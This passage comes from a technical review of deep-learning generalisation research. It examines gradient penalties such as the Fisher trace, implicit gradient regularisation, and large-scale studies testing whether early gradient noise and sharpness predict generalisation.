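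Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues also tried three other penalties. The first uses the ordinary batch gradient, with true labels. The second uses labels drawn uniformly at random from the classes. The third penalises the gradient with respect to the image's pixels instead of the weights. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. All the penalised runs used the small learning rate.

| Network and data | Tuned rate, no penalty | Fisher | True labels | Random labels | Pixels |
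|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.67 | 56.73 | 56.44 | 55.41 | 52.79 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 66.09 | 66.41 | 64.42 | 66.39 | 62.12 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.86 | 49.87 | 47.35 | 48.26 | 45.26 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 53.96 | 57.05 | 57.68 | 58.15 | 58.68 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 76.94 | 79.66 | 75.73 | 79.76 | 75.68 |

Training with the Fisher penalty at a small learning rate beat training at the tuned rate in all five settings, though by only 0.3 points on DenseNet. The comparison favoured the penalty, because most of the penalised runs used the best of ten coefficients as well as a learning rate derived from the earlier search. This extra tuning might explain a lead of a few tenths of a point, but not the 13-point gain on VGG-11. On CIFAR-100, the Wide ResNet did best with the pixel penalty and worst with the Fisher penalty.

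The penalty also stopped some networks from fitting all of their training data. On TinyImageNet, final training accuracy fell from 99.96% to 81.05%. The generalisation gap shrank from about 47 points to 24, mostly because training accuracy fell, while test accuracy rose by only 4 points. Judging the penalty by the gap would therefore greatly overstate how much it improved the classifier.

At the tuned learning rate, with standard data augmentation, the Fisher penalty improved accuracy in four of five settings:

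| Network and data | No penalty | Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.70% | 60.00% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.41% | 74.19% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 59.82% | 65.08% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 69.48% | 71.53% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 87.16% | 87.52% |

The differences for DenseNet and the small network are within the spread between runs. The gains of more than 5 points for VGG-11 and on TinyImageNet are harder to explain if the penalty only duplicates the effect of a high learning rate. Either the tuned rate still leaves gradients larger than ideal, or the penalty also helps in some other way.

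The penalty can also make up for the accuracy lost with large batches. Increasing the batch size tenfold cut the small network's accuracy from 76.94% to 73.7%. Halving the learning rate alone gave 73.59%, but halving it and adding the Fisher penalty raised accuracy to 78.7%.

Novack and colleagues ran a broader test in 2022, penalising gradients averaged over small groups of images within each large batch. The Fisher version fully recovered small-batch accuracy on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and a set of house-number photographs, and the true-label version nearly did. On CIFAR-10, the Fisher version fell short by about 0.4 points and the true-label version by about 0.3. Two other penalties used the derivatives of the network's outputs but ignored how the loss weights those outputs, and they did not recover small-batch accuracy. Making the outputs less sensitive to the network's parameters is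 therefore not enough, and the weighting by predicted probabilities seems to matter.

The true-label penalty stopped the early spike in gradient norm but later pushed the norm far below its level in small-batch training. The Fisher penalty kept the norm closer to the small-batch level throughout. Novack and colleagues suggest that this closer match may explain the Fisher penalty's better accuracy. If so, the benefit does not come only from controlling the gradient norm in the first few epochs.

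### Different penalties at one learning rate

The rival penalties change Tr(F) while the learning rate and batch size stay fixed, so they allow a comparison that the learning-rate plots could not. The table shows test accuracy next to the highest Tr(F) that Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues measured after the first epoch.

| Training | VGG-11: peak Tr(F) | VGG-11: accuracy | Small network: peak Tr(F) | Small network: accuracy |
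|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rate, no penalty | 148 | 36.86% | 52 | 71.32% |
| Small rate, pixels | 103 | 45.26% | 48 | 75.68% |
| Small rate, Fisher | 65 | 49.87% | 20 | 79.66% |
| Small rate, random labels | 63 | 48.26% | 25 | 79.76% |
| Small rate, true labels | 59 | 47.35% | 25 | 75.73% |
| Tuned rate, no penalty | 51 | 45.86% | 24 | 76.94% |

Both networks had better accuracy when their very high peaks were reduced. Among the four VGG-11 results with peaks of 65 or less, however, lower peaks went with lower accuracy. In the small network, three training methods with peaks of 24 to 25 differed in accuracy by up to 4 points. DenseNet reached almost the same accuracy with the tuned learning rate and with the Fisher penalty, although the peaks were 25 and 66.

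If these changes affected accuracy only through Tr(F), equal peaks should give roughly equal accuracy. The table doesn't report the spread between seeds, so some of the smaller differences may be noise, and the peak is only one summary of the curve. Still, the data better fit the weaker claim that a very high Tr(F) is a bad sign for accuracy, but that below some level its exact value is a poor guide.

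The success of random labels has two possible explanations. Early in training, when the network's predictions are close to uniform, drawing labels from the network is almost the same as drawing them at random. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues take the similar results as further evidence that the early phase matters. But the two penalties differ once the network grows confident. In the truck-and-frog example with p = 0.99, the squared gradient norm averages 0.0099 for labels drawn from the network and 0.49 for random ones. The random-label penalty then discourages confident predictions, which the Fisher penalty does not do, and this could improve accuracy whether or not the early phase matters.

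### When the penalty starts

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues also tried starting the Fisher penalty after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 epochs. A short delay sometimes helped, but late starts gave clearly worse final accuracy and did not close the accuracy gap to training with the tuned learning rate.

A shorter penalty period alone is unlikely to explain this, since starting the penalty at epoch 32 of 300 still leaves it active for 268 epochs. But the late-start runs used the coefficient that worked best in the earlier experiment, and a late start may need a different one. The paper also does not report a test in which the penalty is active early and then switched off. Without one, we can conclude that the penalty must start early, but not that penalising only the early epochs is enough.

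In 2019, Golatkar and colleagues tested the effects of stopping weight decay and data augmentation early and of starting them late. ResNet-18 networks trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 lost no measurable accuracy if either form of regularisation stopped after about 100 epochs. Delaying weight decay by 50 epochs raised the test error from 5% to 7%, even though the delayed runs finished with the same loss function as runs with weight decay throughout. The weights kept changing after each switch, so the networks were not simply stuck. The timing of augmentation mattered less, and applying it for 50 epochs helped about equally at most points in training.

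These results make it plausible that a regulariser's benefit is decided early in training, but "early" here means the first 50 to 100 epochs, whereas Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues measured Tr(F) after only 2 to 7. Weight decay raised the peak of Tr(F), so an early regulariser can work without lowering it. *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay* (Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes, 2020) reports that applying weight decay only at the start keeps the weights small for the rest of training, so a brief intervention can have a continuing effect through the scale of the weights.

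Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, can also benefit from a weaker penalty early in training, much as a short delay helped the Fisher penalty. *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?* (Zhao, Zhang and Hu, 2024) reports that gradient penalties can reduce accuracy when combined with learning-rate warmup and an adaptive optimiser, which sets step sizes from running gradient statistics. The paper attributes the harm to instability in these statistics at the start of training. Relaxing the penalty during warmup improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 3% over a constant penalty.

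### Wrong labels

To find out how the penalty improves accuracy, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to 25% or 50% of CIFAR-100's training images. They compared the Fisher and random-label penalties with mixup, a standard method that trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Network | Random labels in the data | No penalty | Mixup | Fisher | Random-label penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
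| VGG-11 | 25% | 41.74% | 52.31% | 60.18% | 58.46% |
| ResNet-52 | 25% | 53.30% | 61.61% | 58.31% | 57.60% |
| VGG-11 | 50% | 30.05% | 39.15% | 51.33% | 50.33% |
| ResNet-52 | 50% | 43.35% | 51.71% | 47.99% | 50.08% |

Their explanation starts from the fact that one step of gradient descent on an example lowers its loss by about η‖∇ℓ‖², so examples with smaller gradients are learned more slowly. Suppose the network gives every class the same probability for a wrongly labelled image. A label drawn from the network then has the same distribution as the random training label, so the Fisher penalty directly shrinks that image's gradient. Correctly labelled images tend to be learned sooner, and their gradients are already smaller, so the penalty should slow them less.

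The measured gradients and training accuracies fit this account. At the same training accuracy on correctly labelled images, penalised networks had memorised fewer wrong labels. But the penalty also slowed learning of the correct labels. With 25% random labels, VGG-11's final training accuracy on the correctly labelled images was 79.52% with the penalty and 99.79% without it. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues list this slowdown as a limitation because it could cause underfitting at very low learning rates.

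CIFAR-100 contains some labelling errors, so less memorisation could explain part of the gain on the original data. It probably explains much more of the 21-point gain when half the labels were random. These experiments also removed weight decay, leaving the unpenalised networks little protection against memorising.

### Two parents and sixteen continuations

The branching experiment described earlier tests whether an early difference lasts. Two networks were trained differently for 20 epochs, and each was then continued eight times under the same setting. The continuations from the network with high early Tr(F) always ended in sharper minima, as measured by Tr(H).

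The sixteen runs all descend from two parents, so they are not independent tests. Frankle and colleagues' copying experiments suggest that eight copies made from one parent at epoch 20 explore much the same region of the loss landscape. The copies show that later randomness does not erase the difference between these two parents, but they do not show that another parent with low Tr(F) would lead to the same result.

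Eight parents per setting, each with one continuation, would test that. Only the first 20 epochs need repeating, which would add about 7% to total training. If Tr(F) varies among the parents within each setting, one could also check whether those with a lower value finish with better accuracy.

### Why ordinary gradient descent may already penalise gradients

A separate theory, published at about the same time, derives a gradient penalty from the size of the steps. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, compared gradient descent with gradient flow, the smooth path that infinitely small steps would follow. Over a time η, the flow takes the weights from θ to

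θ − η∇L + ½η²H∇L + smaller terms

One step of gradient descent reaches θ − η∇L, so it differs from the flow by −½η²H∇L. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, this difference equals −(η²/4)∇‖∇L‖². A flow on the modified loss

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

makes the same extra movement. It matches a step with an error of order η³, compared with η² for the flow on the original loss.

For the one-weight loss ½λx² with ηλ = 0.2, one step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.8. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies x by 0.819 on the original loss and by 0.803 on the modified loss, so the modified flow is closer to gradient descent. Minima of the original loss remain minima of the modified loss because the gradient is zero there, so the implicit penalty acts by changing the path. In a network with many minima, this can change which minimum training reaches.

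Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the argument to batches. They averaged over all the orders in which one epoch could use its batches, and found that the mean result follows a flow on

L + (η/4)‖g‖² + (η/4B) · (N − B)/(N − 1) · Tr(K)

The learning rate η multiplies both penalties, while the batch size B affects only the one on gradient noise. If that noise dominates and B is much smaller than N, the strength of the total penalty depends on η/B. With η = 0.1, ‖g‖² = 1 and Tr(K) = 100, the total penalty is 0.275 for batches of 10 and about 0.028 for batches of 1,000.

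This theory gives a reason why a high learning rate or a small batch could improve accuracy by shrinking gradients. But both settings are known before training, so also measuring gradient size might not improve a forecast of accuracy.

Smith and colleagues tested the theory by adding the penalty explicitly, as (λ/4) times the squared norm of the batch gradient, where λ is now a coefficient and not a curvature. When they trained a small Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 1/512, the best coefficient was 1/64, the same as the best learning rate without the penalty. Without the penalty, test accuracy peaked at a learning rate 16 times the one that gave the best training accuracy. With the best coefficient, both peaked at 1/256. A high learning rate had lost most of its special benefit, as the theory predicts if the explicit term replaces the implicit one.

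They also separated this effect from that of gradient noise by taking 16 small steps on each batch before moving to the next. At small learning rates, this keeps the randomness per batch about the same but divides the implicit penalty by 16. With this change, the best test accuracy of a larger Wide ResNet fell from 93.5% to 88.8%.

Barrett and Dherin also used an explicit gradient penalty as a control, because the learning rate could affect accuracy in other ways. The penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 12 points, a result they describe as an initial demonstration.

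The derivation is least reliable under the conditions that matter most for early sharpness. At ηλ = 1.9, with λ again the curvature, a step multiplies x by −0.9, while the modified flow multiplies it by 0.02 and never crosses the minimum. The theory therefore does not capture the oscillations that hold sharpness down near the edge of stability. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and their assumption that ηN/B is small. This ratio is about 24 at their own best learning rate with batches of 32. The agreement between the two best values of 1/64 is impressive, but it comes from one small network, and the proof does not guarantee it.

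Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues connect the effect to instability instead. In their experiments, the true-label penalty, the one that follows from the step-size theory, did not match the tuned learning rate for DenseNet and the small network. The theory also does not carry over directly to Adam, a widely used adaptive optimiser. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives a corresponding term involving the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Depending on the settings and the stage of training, this term can penalise that sum, but it more typically makes the sum harder to reduce.

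### Another route from learning rate to accuracy

A high initial learning rate may also help by changing what a network learns first. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with initial rates of 0.1 and 0.01. The low-rate network was more accurate on both training and validation images until the learning rate dropped at epoch 60, after which the high-rate network overtook it. Ranking these two runs by their accuracy in the first few epochs would therefore have given the wrong order.

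To test their explanation, Li and colleagues added an easily memorised patch of 7 × 7 pixels to CIFAR-10. About 20% of the images contained only the original picture, 16% only a patch, and 64% both. The low-rate network learned the patch at once and could then classify images that contained both without learning from the picture. Its accuracy on clean images was 70%, compared with about 83% after training on ordinary CIFAR-10. The high-rate network did not learn the patch until its learning rate dropped, so it first learned from the pictures in most of the dataset.

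Adding noise to the signals inside the network trained at a low learning rate, then reducing it later, also delayed learning of the patch. On ordinary CIFAR-10, this raised validation accuracy by 4.72 points without a gradient penalty, although the noise may itself favour weights to which the outputs are less sensitive. The order of learning and the size of gradients could therefore be two descriptions of one process, or separate effects of the learning rate. The label-noise results suggest some overlap, since the Fisher penalty also delays memorisation.

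### Interventions that raise Tr(F)

High early Tr(F) is not always harmful. Weight decay raised it without reducing accuracy, and gradually unfreezing layers, which Liu and Gurevych studied in 2024, raised it without reducing accuracy on corrupted images.

Liu and Gurevych instead used the measurements to choose when to unfreeze layers. They used a simple rule to detect when Tr(F) stopped changing rapidly, and unfroze the next layers at that interval. Across their MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments, this interval gave better accuracy on corrupted images than a randomly chosen one 83% of the time, compared with 60% for two measures of sharpness. On DomainNet, where a network trains on one style of picture and is tested on others, the Tr(F) rule raised the accuracy of a pretrained vision transformer from 35.34% to 37.86%.

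The rule depends on when Tr(F) levels off, not on how high its value is. Liu and Gurevych conclude that the measurements may not predict accuracy on shifted data but can help decide when to end an intervention. They also delayed the Fisher penalty and found that its effect on shifted data depended on the timing, though the gains were smaller than those from unfreezing.

### A useful regulariser can be a poor predictor

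The penalty experiments give better evidence of causation than the correlation between early Tr(F) and accuracy, because they change gradients at a fixed learning rate. They make it unlikely that gradient size is an irrelevant by-product of the learning rate. However, they cannot isolate the effect of Tr(F), because each penalty also changes learning speed, memorisation and the final fit to the training data. Accuracy differed even when peak Tr(F) was nearly equal, which suggests that at least one of these other changes matters.

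Even if Tr(F) were the cause, it might not predict which ordinary runs generalise best. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* makes this point with weight decay, which often improves test accuracy by penalising the length of the weight vector. That length still does not reliably predict which of many networks generalises best, because rescaling the weights can change it without changing any prediction. A quantity that explains generalisation across many networks should usually be promising to penalise, but penalising a quantity can help even if it does not explain generalisation across networks.

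The penalty coefficient α, like the learning rate and batch size, is known before training starts. To improve a forecast based on these settings, early Tr(F) would have to distinguish between runs that share all three. The penalty experiments don't show whether it can, because they report only one accuracy, or one average, for each choice of settings.

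## Early gradient noise in 2,187 controlled networks

In 2019 Jiang and colleagues tested gradient noise across far more configurations than the learning-rate and penalty experiments did. They trained a network for every combination of seven settings and compared more than 40 quantities with the generalisation gap. Gradient noise after one epoch ranked the networks little better than chance, while gradient noise and sharpness at the end of training ranked them much better.

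### The design

Each setting took three values:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate (SGD with momentum) | 0.01, 0.032, 0.1 |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 |
| Dropout probability | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Weight decay | 0, 0.0001, 0.0005 |
| Depth | 2, 4, 8 blocks of layers |
| Width | 192, 384, 768 channels |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp |

Three choices for each of seven settings give 3⁷ = 2,187 configurations of a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Adam and RMSProp, both adaptive optimisers, used lower learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.001. RMSProp's highest weight decay was 0.0003.

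Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy on the training set reached 0.01, and discarded the fewer than 5% that never reached it. They chose this stopping rule because, after a fixed number of epochs, networks that learn faster would have fitted the training data more closely. The training loss alone could then predict the generalisation gap, and any measurement that tracked the loss would also look like a good predictor.

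They left out data augmentation for a similar reason. Networks trained with augmentation generalised better, but many could not reach a loss of 0.01. A measurement could have ranked networks well just by detecting which ones used augmentation.

Nearly all the finished networks classified more than 99% of the training images correctly, so ranking them by test accuracy would give nearly the same order as ranking them by the gap between training and test accuracy.

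### Two ways to score a ranking

Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when the two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

The invented networks below differ in depth and learning rate.

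| Network | Gradient noise | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, low learning rate | 8 | 20% |
| Shallow, high learning rate | 9 | 18% |
| Deep, low learning rate | 3 | 14% |
| Deep, high learning rate | 4 | 12% |

Four of the six pairs match a shallow network with a deep one, and in each of these the shallow network has both more noise and a larger gap. In the other two pairs, the networks have equal depth and the noisier one has the smaller gap, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Noise seems to be a fair predictor, although it predicts the wrong order in every comparison between learning rates.

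The granulated coefficient Ψ shows this. For each setting, Jiang and colleagues take groups of networks that differ only in that setting, calculate τ within each group and average the results. Ψ is the mean of these averages across all the settings. In the example, the average τ is 1 for depth and −1 for learning rate, so Ψ = 0. In the real networks, a measurement that captured depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have reached τ = 0.362 but only Ψ = 0.11.

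### Noise after one epoch

The early measurement is the variance of the gradient across training examples, taken after the first epoch. Because it uses single examples, it avoids the bias that comes from measuring each run on its own training batches. The sharpness measure in the table is magnitude-aware and is computed on finished networks. It depends on how large a relative change in the weights, in the worst direction, is needed to raise training error to 10%.

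The last column ranks the networks by seven rules of thumb, without measuring anything. Under these rules, the gap should be smaller with a higher learning rate, a smaller batch, more dropout, more weight decay, more layers or more channels. It should also be smaller with SGD than with Adam, and smaller with Adam than with RMSProp.

| Only this setting varies | Noise after 1 epoch | Final noise | Final sharpness | Rule of thumb |
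|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.376 | 0.427 | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Batch size | 0.071 | 0.452 | 0.570 | 0.652 |
| Dropout | 0.378 | 0.119 | 0.148 | 0.969 |
| Weight decay | 0.221 | 0.432 | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Optimiser | 0.121 | 0.245 | 0.297 | −0.055 |
| Width | 0.037 | 0.230 | 0.269 | 0.171 |
| Depth | −0.517 | 0.141 | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Average (Ψ) | 0.098 | 0.292 | 0.516 | 0.588 |
| τ over all networks | 0.070 | 0.311 | 0.484 | – |

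A τ of 0.070 means that ranking networks by early gradient noise would order 53 or 54 pairs in 100 correctly. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues calculated the score of an observer who sees each network's true generalisation gap with random error added. Even when the error had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is very large for this purpose, the observer still scored τ = 0.241 and Ψ = 0.136.

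The researchers estimated the training loss from 100 random batches because repeatedly checking it on the whole training set would have taken too much computation. The final losses therefore differed slightly from 0.01. With τ = 0.149 and Ψ = 0.147, these accidental differences predicted the gap better than early noise did.

Depth explains much of the poor result. Deeper networks had smaller gaps but more gradient noise after one epoch, so noise wrongly predicted larger gaps for them. The other six coefficients average 0.20. Early noise may therefore be more useful in a search that keeps the architecture fixed, but even there the rules of thumb do better, averaging 0.53.

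The learning-rate result agrees in direction with the break-even experiments, where a higher learning rate lowered gradient noise. The batch-size result is much weaker than those experiments suggest. The break-even experiments compared peak noise for batches of 10 and 100, whereas Jiang and colleagues took one reading at a fixed epoch, and their batch sizes differed only fourfold. After one epoch, a run with batches of 32 has also made four times as many updates as a run with batches of 128.

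Early noise looked like a worse predictor when Jiang and colleagues repeated the whole experiment. Over five repeats, its average τ was −0.025 and its average Ψ was 0.026. The learning-rate coefficient fell from 0.376 to 0.269, and the batch-size coefficient fell to −0.038. Jiang and colleagues describe the variation between repeats as very small for all measures, but the standard deviation of τ for early noise was 0.048, larger in magnitude than the average. In their single run on photographs of house numbers, the learning-rate coefficient was −0.02. The final sharpness measure was more stable, with an average Ψ of 0.512 over the five repeats on CIFAR-10.

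### Slow starts and small gaps

The number of updates a network needed to reach a training loss of 0.1 predicted the gap better than early noise did. The correlation was negative (τ = −0.264, Ψ = −0.279), so networks that took longer tended to generalise better. The number of updates from a loss of 0.1 to 0.01 barely predicted the gap (Ψ = −0.016).

This does not mean that slowing down training will improve a network. Dropout and weight decay make the training data harder to fit and also reduce the generalisation gap, which could explain their strong coefficients (−0.861 and −0.628). The batch-size coefficient (−0.664) arises partly because an epoch contains more updates when the batches are smaller. The coefficient was a modest −0.255 when only the learning rate varied, and +0.440 when only depth varied.

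Training reaches a loss of 0.1 much later than the first few epochs, since random guessing gives a loss of 2.3. The result is still relevant to early measurements because it shows how much information the loss curve can contain.

### Why varying only the learning rate is not enough

The coefficient of 0.376 comes from groups of networks with the same batch size, depth and other settings, so those settings can't create the correlation. But the learning rate still differs within each group, and it can affect both gradient noise and the generalisation gap.

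A short calculation shows how this could produce the result. Suppose early noise reflects the learning rate imperfectly and has no other connection with the gap. If noise orders 76% of the pairs by learning rate, with the lower rate giving more noise, its coefficient with learning rate is 0.52. The coefficient of learning rate with the gap is 0.733. If the errors in the two orderings are independent, noise and gap will have a coefficient of

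0.52 × 0.733 ≈ 0.38

which is close to the observed 0.376. The observed correlation is therefore what one would expect from a rough indicator of the learning rate.

Testing whether noise adds anything beyond learning rate requires comparing networks whose learning rates are the same or already accounted for. In the table's rows for dropout, weight decay, width and depth, both learning rate and batch size are fixed, and the coefficients for early noise average 0.03. This average excludes the optimiser row because changing the optimiser also changes the learning rate. Each of the four rows has its own confounder, since the setting that varies can affect noise and gap separately. For example, the positive coefficient for dropout might arise in the same way as the one for learning rate.

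Jiang and colleagues also used a test based on conditional mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another when certain facts are already available. For two networks, let V_noise be +1 if the first has more noise and −1 otherwise, and let V_gap do the same for the gap. Let S be a set of settings whose values we know for both networks. The score is

I(V_noise; V_gap | S) / H(V_gap | S)

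The score is the fraction by which gradient noise reduces the remaining uncertainty about which network has the larger gap. It runs from 0, for no information, to 1, for complete information.

As an example, suppose each network in a pair is equally likely to have the larger gap, which is one bit of uncertainty. If noise orders 60% of pairs correctly, the uncertainty falls to

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.971 bits

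and the score is 0.029. A measurement that is always wrong scores 1, because one can reverse its answers.

The table gives the scores when S contains only the learning rate. For the simple case just described, the last column converts each score into the share of pairs that a measurement would have to order correctly, after any reversal.

| Measurement | Score given the learning rates | Equivalent share of pairs |
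|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.0005 | 51% |
| Noise after 1 epoch | 0.0028 | 53% |
| Updates to reach a loss of 0.1 | 0.0397 | 62% |
| Final noise | 0.0473 | 63% |
| Final sharpness | 0.1228 | 70% |

Early noise thus adds almost nothing once we know the two learning rates. Depth is again part of the reason. If we know the two depths instead, the score for early noise rises to 0.063, equivalent to ordering about 65% of pairs correctly. But the learning rates then vary freely, which could explain the increase.

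The informative scores would be those with both depth and learning rate known, but Jiang and colleagues report only the lowest score across all sets of up to two known settings. That score is 0.0013 for early gradient noise and 0.054 for final sharpness. Final sharpness therefore keeps some predictive value whichever two settings are known, though the other five still vary.

S could not include all seven settings, because with one network per configuration they would identify each network and leave no uncertainty for a measurement to remove. One could instead use the repeats to compare the five networks within each configuration, as suggested earlier for the Fisher trace. With about 10,000 networks, this comparison would detect a correlation as small as 0.03 four times out of five. The published tables average the coefficients over the repeats, so they do not show whether noise distinguishes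 networks with the same configuration.

### Averages can hide complete failures

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to the averaging in Ψ. It argues that a theory of generalisation is only as strong as its weakest part. A measure that ranks networks well on average may fail completely for certain changes, and those failures can show what the theory is missing.

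An environment is a pair of configurations that differ in one setting, which can be the learning rate, depth, width, number of training images or dataset (CIFAR-10 or house numbers). Ten networks were trained with each configuration, which gives 100 comparisons per environment. The sign-error is the share of comparisons that a measure gets wrong, with more weight on larger differences in the generalisation gap. It is 0 for a perfect measure and 0.5 for random guessing. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any environment.

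All 24 measures tested had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that each had at least one environment in which it ordered the networks wrongly for every combination of seeds. The result comes from about 1.6 million comparisons, all between trained networks.

The results for single settings show where the measures failed:

- Most measures handled changes in the number of training images well, but some increased with more data while the gap shrank, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
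- Most measures failed in many of the depth environments. One magnitude-aware flatness measure did well between 3 and 4 layers and failed completely between 4 and 5.
- Measures based on the size of the weights did best when only the learning rate changed.
- Width changed the gap so little that only 328 of 4,000 environments had differences larger than the random error.

The width result also affects how to read the earlier coefficients, because Jiang and colleagues did not filter out differences too small to measure reliably. Some of their low coefficients may therefore reflect noise in the generalisation gap. The two studies' averages are also not directly comparable, because the studies trained different networks and Dziugaite and colleagues used no dropout.

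Requiring a measure to succeed in every environment is a very strict test, because one bad pair out of thousands gives it the worst possible score. Someone choosing among configurations may be satisfied with a measure that works in 90% of cases, and some measures were fairly reliable at that level when only the house-number photographs were considered. But early gradient noise did badly even on average when depth changed. Its average coefficient for depth was −0.517, which implies a sign-error of about 0.76, worse than a coin flip.

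A measure can predict good generalisation without causing it. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, which separates two classes using the shortest weight vector that keeps every example at least a fixed distance from the boundary. The length of that vector gives a valid bound on the error, but multiplying the finished weights by ten changes the length without changing any predictions. The length is informative because of how the procedure chose the weights, and it stops being informative if someone changes them afterwards. Early gradient noise could likewise be a useful predictor under one training method but not another.

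### Following measures through training

Most of the later large comparisons measured only trained networks. For *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (2021), however, Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues saved the weights of every network after every epoch. They trained 6,720 configurations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 70 epochs each, varying the learning rate, weight decay, number of channels and optimiser but keeping the batch size at 256.

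They computed four measures directly from the layers' weight matrices and did not measure gradients or curvature. The best two were effective rank, which describes how many directions a layer's output uses, and stable quality, which combines a similar count with the layer's numerical sensitivity.

In the first epochs, the measures were weak predictors of performance because the random starting weights still dominated the matrices. Correlations with test accuracy levelled off after about 10 epochs and correlations with the generalisation gap after about 40, with some eventually coming close to 1. A measure can therefore become useful for predicting accuracy long before it is useful for predicting the gap, so a study that looks at only accuracy or only the gap may reach the wrong conclusion about when to measure.

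These correlations are weaker evidence than they may appear that early gradient noise predicts final performance. Jaegerman and colleagues saved weights and performance at every epoch, and their plots seem to pair measurements with performance at the same stage. If so, a strong correlation at epoch 10 would relate gradient noise to accuracy at epoch 10, and the networks could rank differently at the end of training. Learning rate and weight decay also vary among the networks in each correlation, so either could cause part of it.

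The same paper includes a warning that results from short training may not hold for long training. In an existing collection of networks with different architectures, the pattern of correlations after 12 epochs differed from that after 90 or 200 epochs.

### Corrupted images

In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) asked whether such measures still work when the test images differ from the training images. They trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and tested them on images with added corruptions and small perturbations. They calculated every measure after training, without using the altered images.

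Sharpness measures were still among the more consistent, but the results depended on which training setting varied. For one architecture on corrupted images, many measures performed close to chance or worse when only the learning rate differed, but much better when only weight decay differed. In the 2019 study, by contrast, final sharpness had a high coefficient for learning rate, though that study stopped training each network at the same loss and used ordinary test images.

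Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to select one network from a group. They scored the choice by its regret, which is 0 for the network with the smallest gap on the altered images and 1 for the network with the largest.

| Method of selection | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.132 |
| Size of the gradient with respect to the image | 0.135 |
| Accuracy on held-out, unaltered images | 0.178 |
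| Training loss | 0.195 |
| Random choice | 0.394 |

Sharpness had lower average regret than ordinary validation accuracy, but their 95% intervals overlap widely (0.084 to 0.188 and 0.111 to 0.255), and there were only 26 groups. The comparison also favours measures of the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images, since that gap is the score. A network can therefore have low regret because it fits its training data poorly. The groups include only networks with a training loss of 0.01 or less, a limit the researchers did not set in advance.

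One of their checks comes close to a test of incremental prediction. Calibration error on the training data had a regret of 0.206, which rose to 0.307 when they removed the part that training loss and training error could explain. At least among these networks, most of its value for selection came from information that was already available. Applying the same procedure to sharpness would show whether it adds any information beyond the loss.

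### Sharpness and complexity together

Two of the measures from 2019 combined sharpness with the length of the weight vector in a single formula. Their Ψ values were 0.360 and 0.398, and removing the length made little difference. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) argues that the formulas may have lost information, and treats sharpness and complexity as separate numbers.

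If one network is both less sharp and less complex than another, it should have the smaller gap. The study's contradiction rate is how often this prediction is wrong. Pairs in which one network is sharper and the other more complex do not count, because the theory makes no prediction about them without a formula for weighing sharpness against complexity.

For each combination of architecture, optimiser and dataset, the researchers trained at least 48 networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and momentum. They kept those with a training loss of 0.01 or less. The best measure of complexity was the function norm, the overall size of a network's class scores on a fixed set of images. Rescaling the weights without changing the outputs does not affect the norm.

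The function norm, combined with a sharpness measure based on fairly large random changes to the weights, gave a contradiction rate of 1.5% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A linear formula with the same two measurements explained 95% of the variance in the gap. For a VGG-13, the figures were 2.8% and 97%. The method failed for a Wide ResNet without batch normalisation, where the contradiction rate was 31.3% and the formula explained only 32% of the variance.

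These results are far better than the combined scores from 2019, but partly because the methods differ in several ways. A Ψ of 0.398 means that a measure orders about 30% of all pairs wrongly. The contradiction rate excludes the pairs on which sharpness and complexity disagree, which are probably harder to order. Ψ also averages over changes in depth, width, dropout and optimiser, whereas each 2026 figure above comes from networks with the same architecture and optimiser.

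The definition of the gap matters even more. The 2026 study measures it in cross-entropy, while Jiang and colleagues use the error rate. A network with larger scores is more confident, so each test image it gets wrong adds more to its cross-entropy. The function norm can therefore predict the gap in loss partly because it measures confidence, even among networks with the same test accuracy. The gap in loss can diverge from test accuracy, as it did in Balsubramani's experiments with momentum.

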